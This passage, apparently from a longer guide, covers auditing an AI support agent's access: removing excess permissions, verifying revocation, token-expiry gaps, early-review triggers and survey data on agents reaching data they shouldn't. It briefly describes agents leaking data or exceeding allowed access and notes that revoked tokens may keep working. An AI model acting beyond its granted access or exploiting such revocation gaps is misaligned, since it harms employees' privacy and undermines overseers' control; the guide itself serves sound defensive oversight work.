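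The company should remove the agent from the all-staff group even though the last row shows zero. If another update in the autumn adds a way for data to leave, 780 fewer files will be at risk. The company should also remove the agent's permission to change tickets' status, since the January job is over.

The agent could still repeat one employee's details in a reply to another. To prevent this, the company needs a separate session for each ticket and a Progent-style rule that blocks the session from accessing other tickets.

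The head of IT support owns the agent and can propose these changes, but someone outside that team should approve them, because an owner who depends on the agent has a reason to keep permissions that might be useful later.

### Testing that the access is gone

After an administrator has made the changes, the reviewer uses the agent's account to try each forbidden action on harmless material. The account shouldn't be able to open a dummy file shared with all staff or change the status of a test ticket, and the agent shouldn't be able to open an unused address on the company's web server. The reviewer can also put an unusual phrase in a reply on a test ticket and check that the phrase doesn't appear in Friday's digest.

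This matters most where the review software can't remove access itself. For example, Entra lets a company upload a list of who has access to an unconnected application. In *Challenges with custom data provided resource reviews*, an administrator, ritmo2k (2026), complained that the process then relies on someone uploading confirmation of each removal, so access may remain if that person makes a mistake.

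The company should also test how fast it can cut off the agent's access in an emergency. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its access token valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose the agent opens one test file a minute using a token that lasts an hour, and the reviewer revokes its access after 10 minutes. If the drive checks permissions on every request, the agent should fail to open the next file. If the old token keeps working until it expires, the agent can open up to 50 more.

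In a second test, the company stops the task without revoking the token, then checks whether another program can still use the token. The company should record both results, because the person responding to a real leak needs to know whether one action is enough to stop it.

### Events that should trigger an early review

The agent was in the all-staff group for about four months before the July review. A review triggered when it joined the group would have caught the problem almost immediately. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different execution environment. The company should add to this list any change in who reads the agent's output, because such a change can make a reply unsafe even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

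| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| An update adds a tool or a write action | New combinations, before the agent can use it |
| The agent's account joins a group | Which files the group can open |
| A contractor or another agent gains access to the queue | Who can now read the agent's replies |
| The agent may act without approval where it once needed it | The most serious action it can complete alone |
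| The company switches to a new model | How well the new model resists injected instructions |
| The agent's owner leaves | Whether anyone still needs the agent |
| The agent leaks data or attempts a forbidden action | Everything, starting with what to shut off |

Some of these checks take only a few minutes. If the agent's account joins a group, for example, the reviewer can list the files the account can now open instead of repeating the whole July review. People are also more likely to do short checks properly. Microsoft warns that the quality of access reviews may suffer if a company holds them too often or has too few reviewers.

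### Do reviews reduce incidents?

The survey that Zorz describes suggests that many organisations would struggle to review their agents' permissions thoroughly, though it doesn't measure how many review them regularly. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Without a full record of an agent's actions, a reviewer can't fully compare the permissions it uses with the ones it has.

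Permissions also seem to be a low priority. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Still, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. The Illumio vice president says companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they postpone restrictions until they understand it better and then rarely get around to adding them.

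In one survey, three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had reached data it shouldn't have seen. The survey didn't compare organisations that review permissions with those that don't, so it can't show whether reviews help.

No published study appears to have shown that permission reviews reduce incidents involving agents. Reviews are most likely to help when they lead someone to remove access. Reviewers who approve every permission add work without making the agent safer. A company can at least record how many permissions each review removes and how long the agent had them. A company with many agents could review a random half first, then compare how often the agents in each half open files their tasks don't need.
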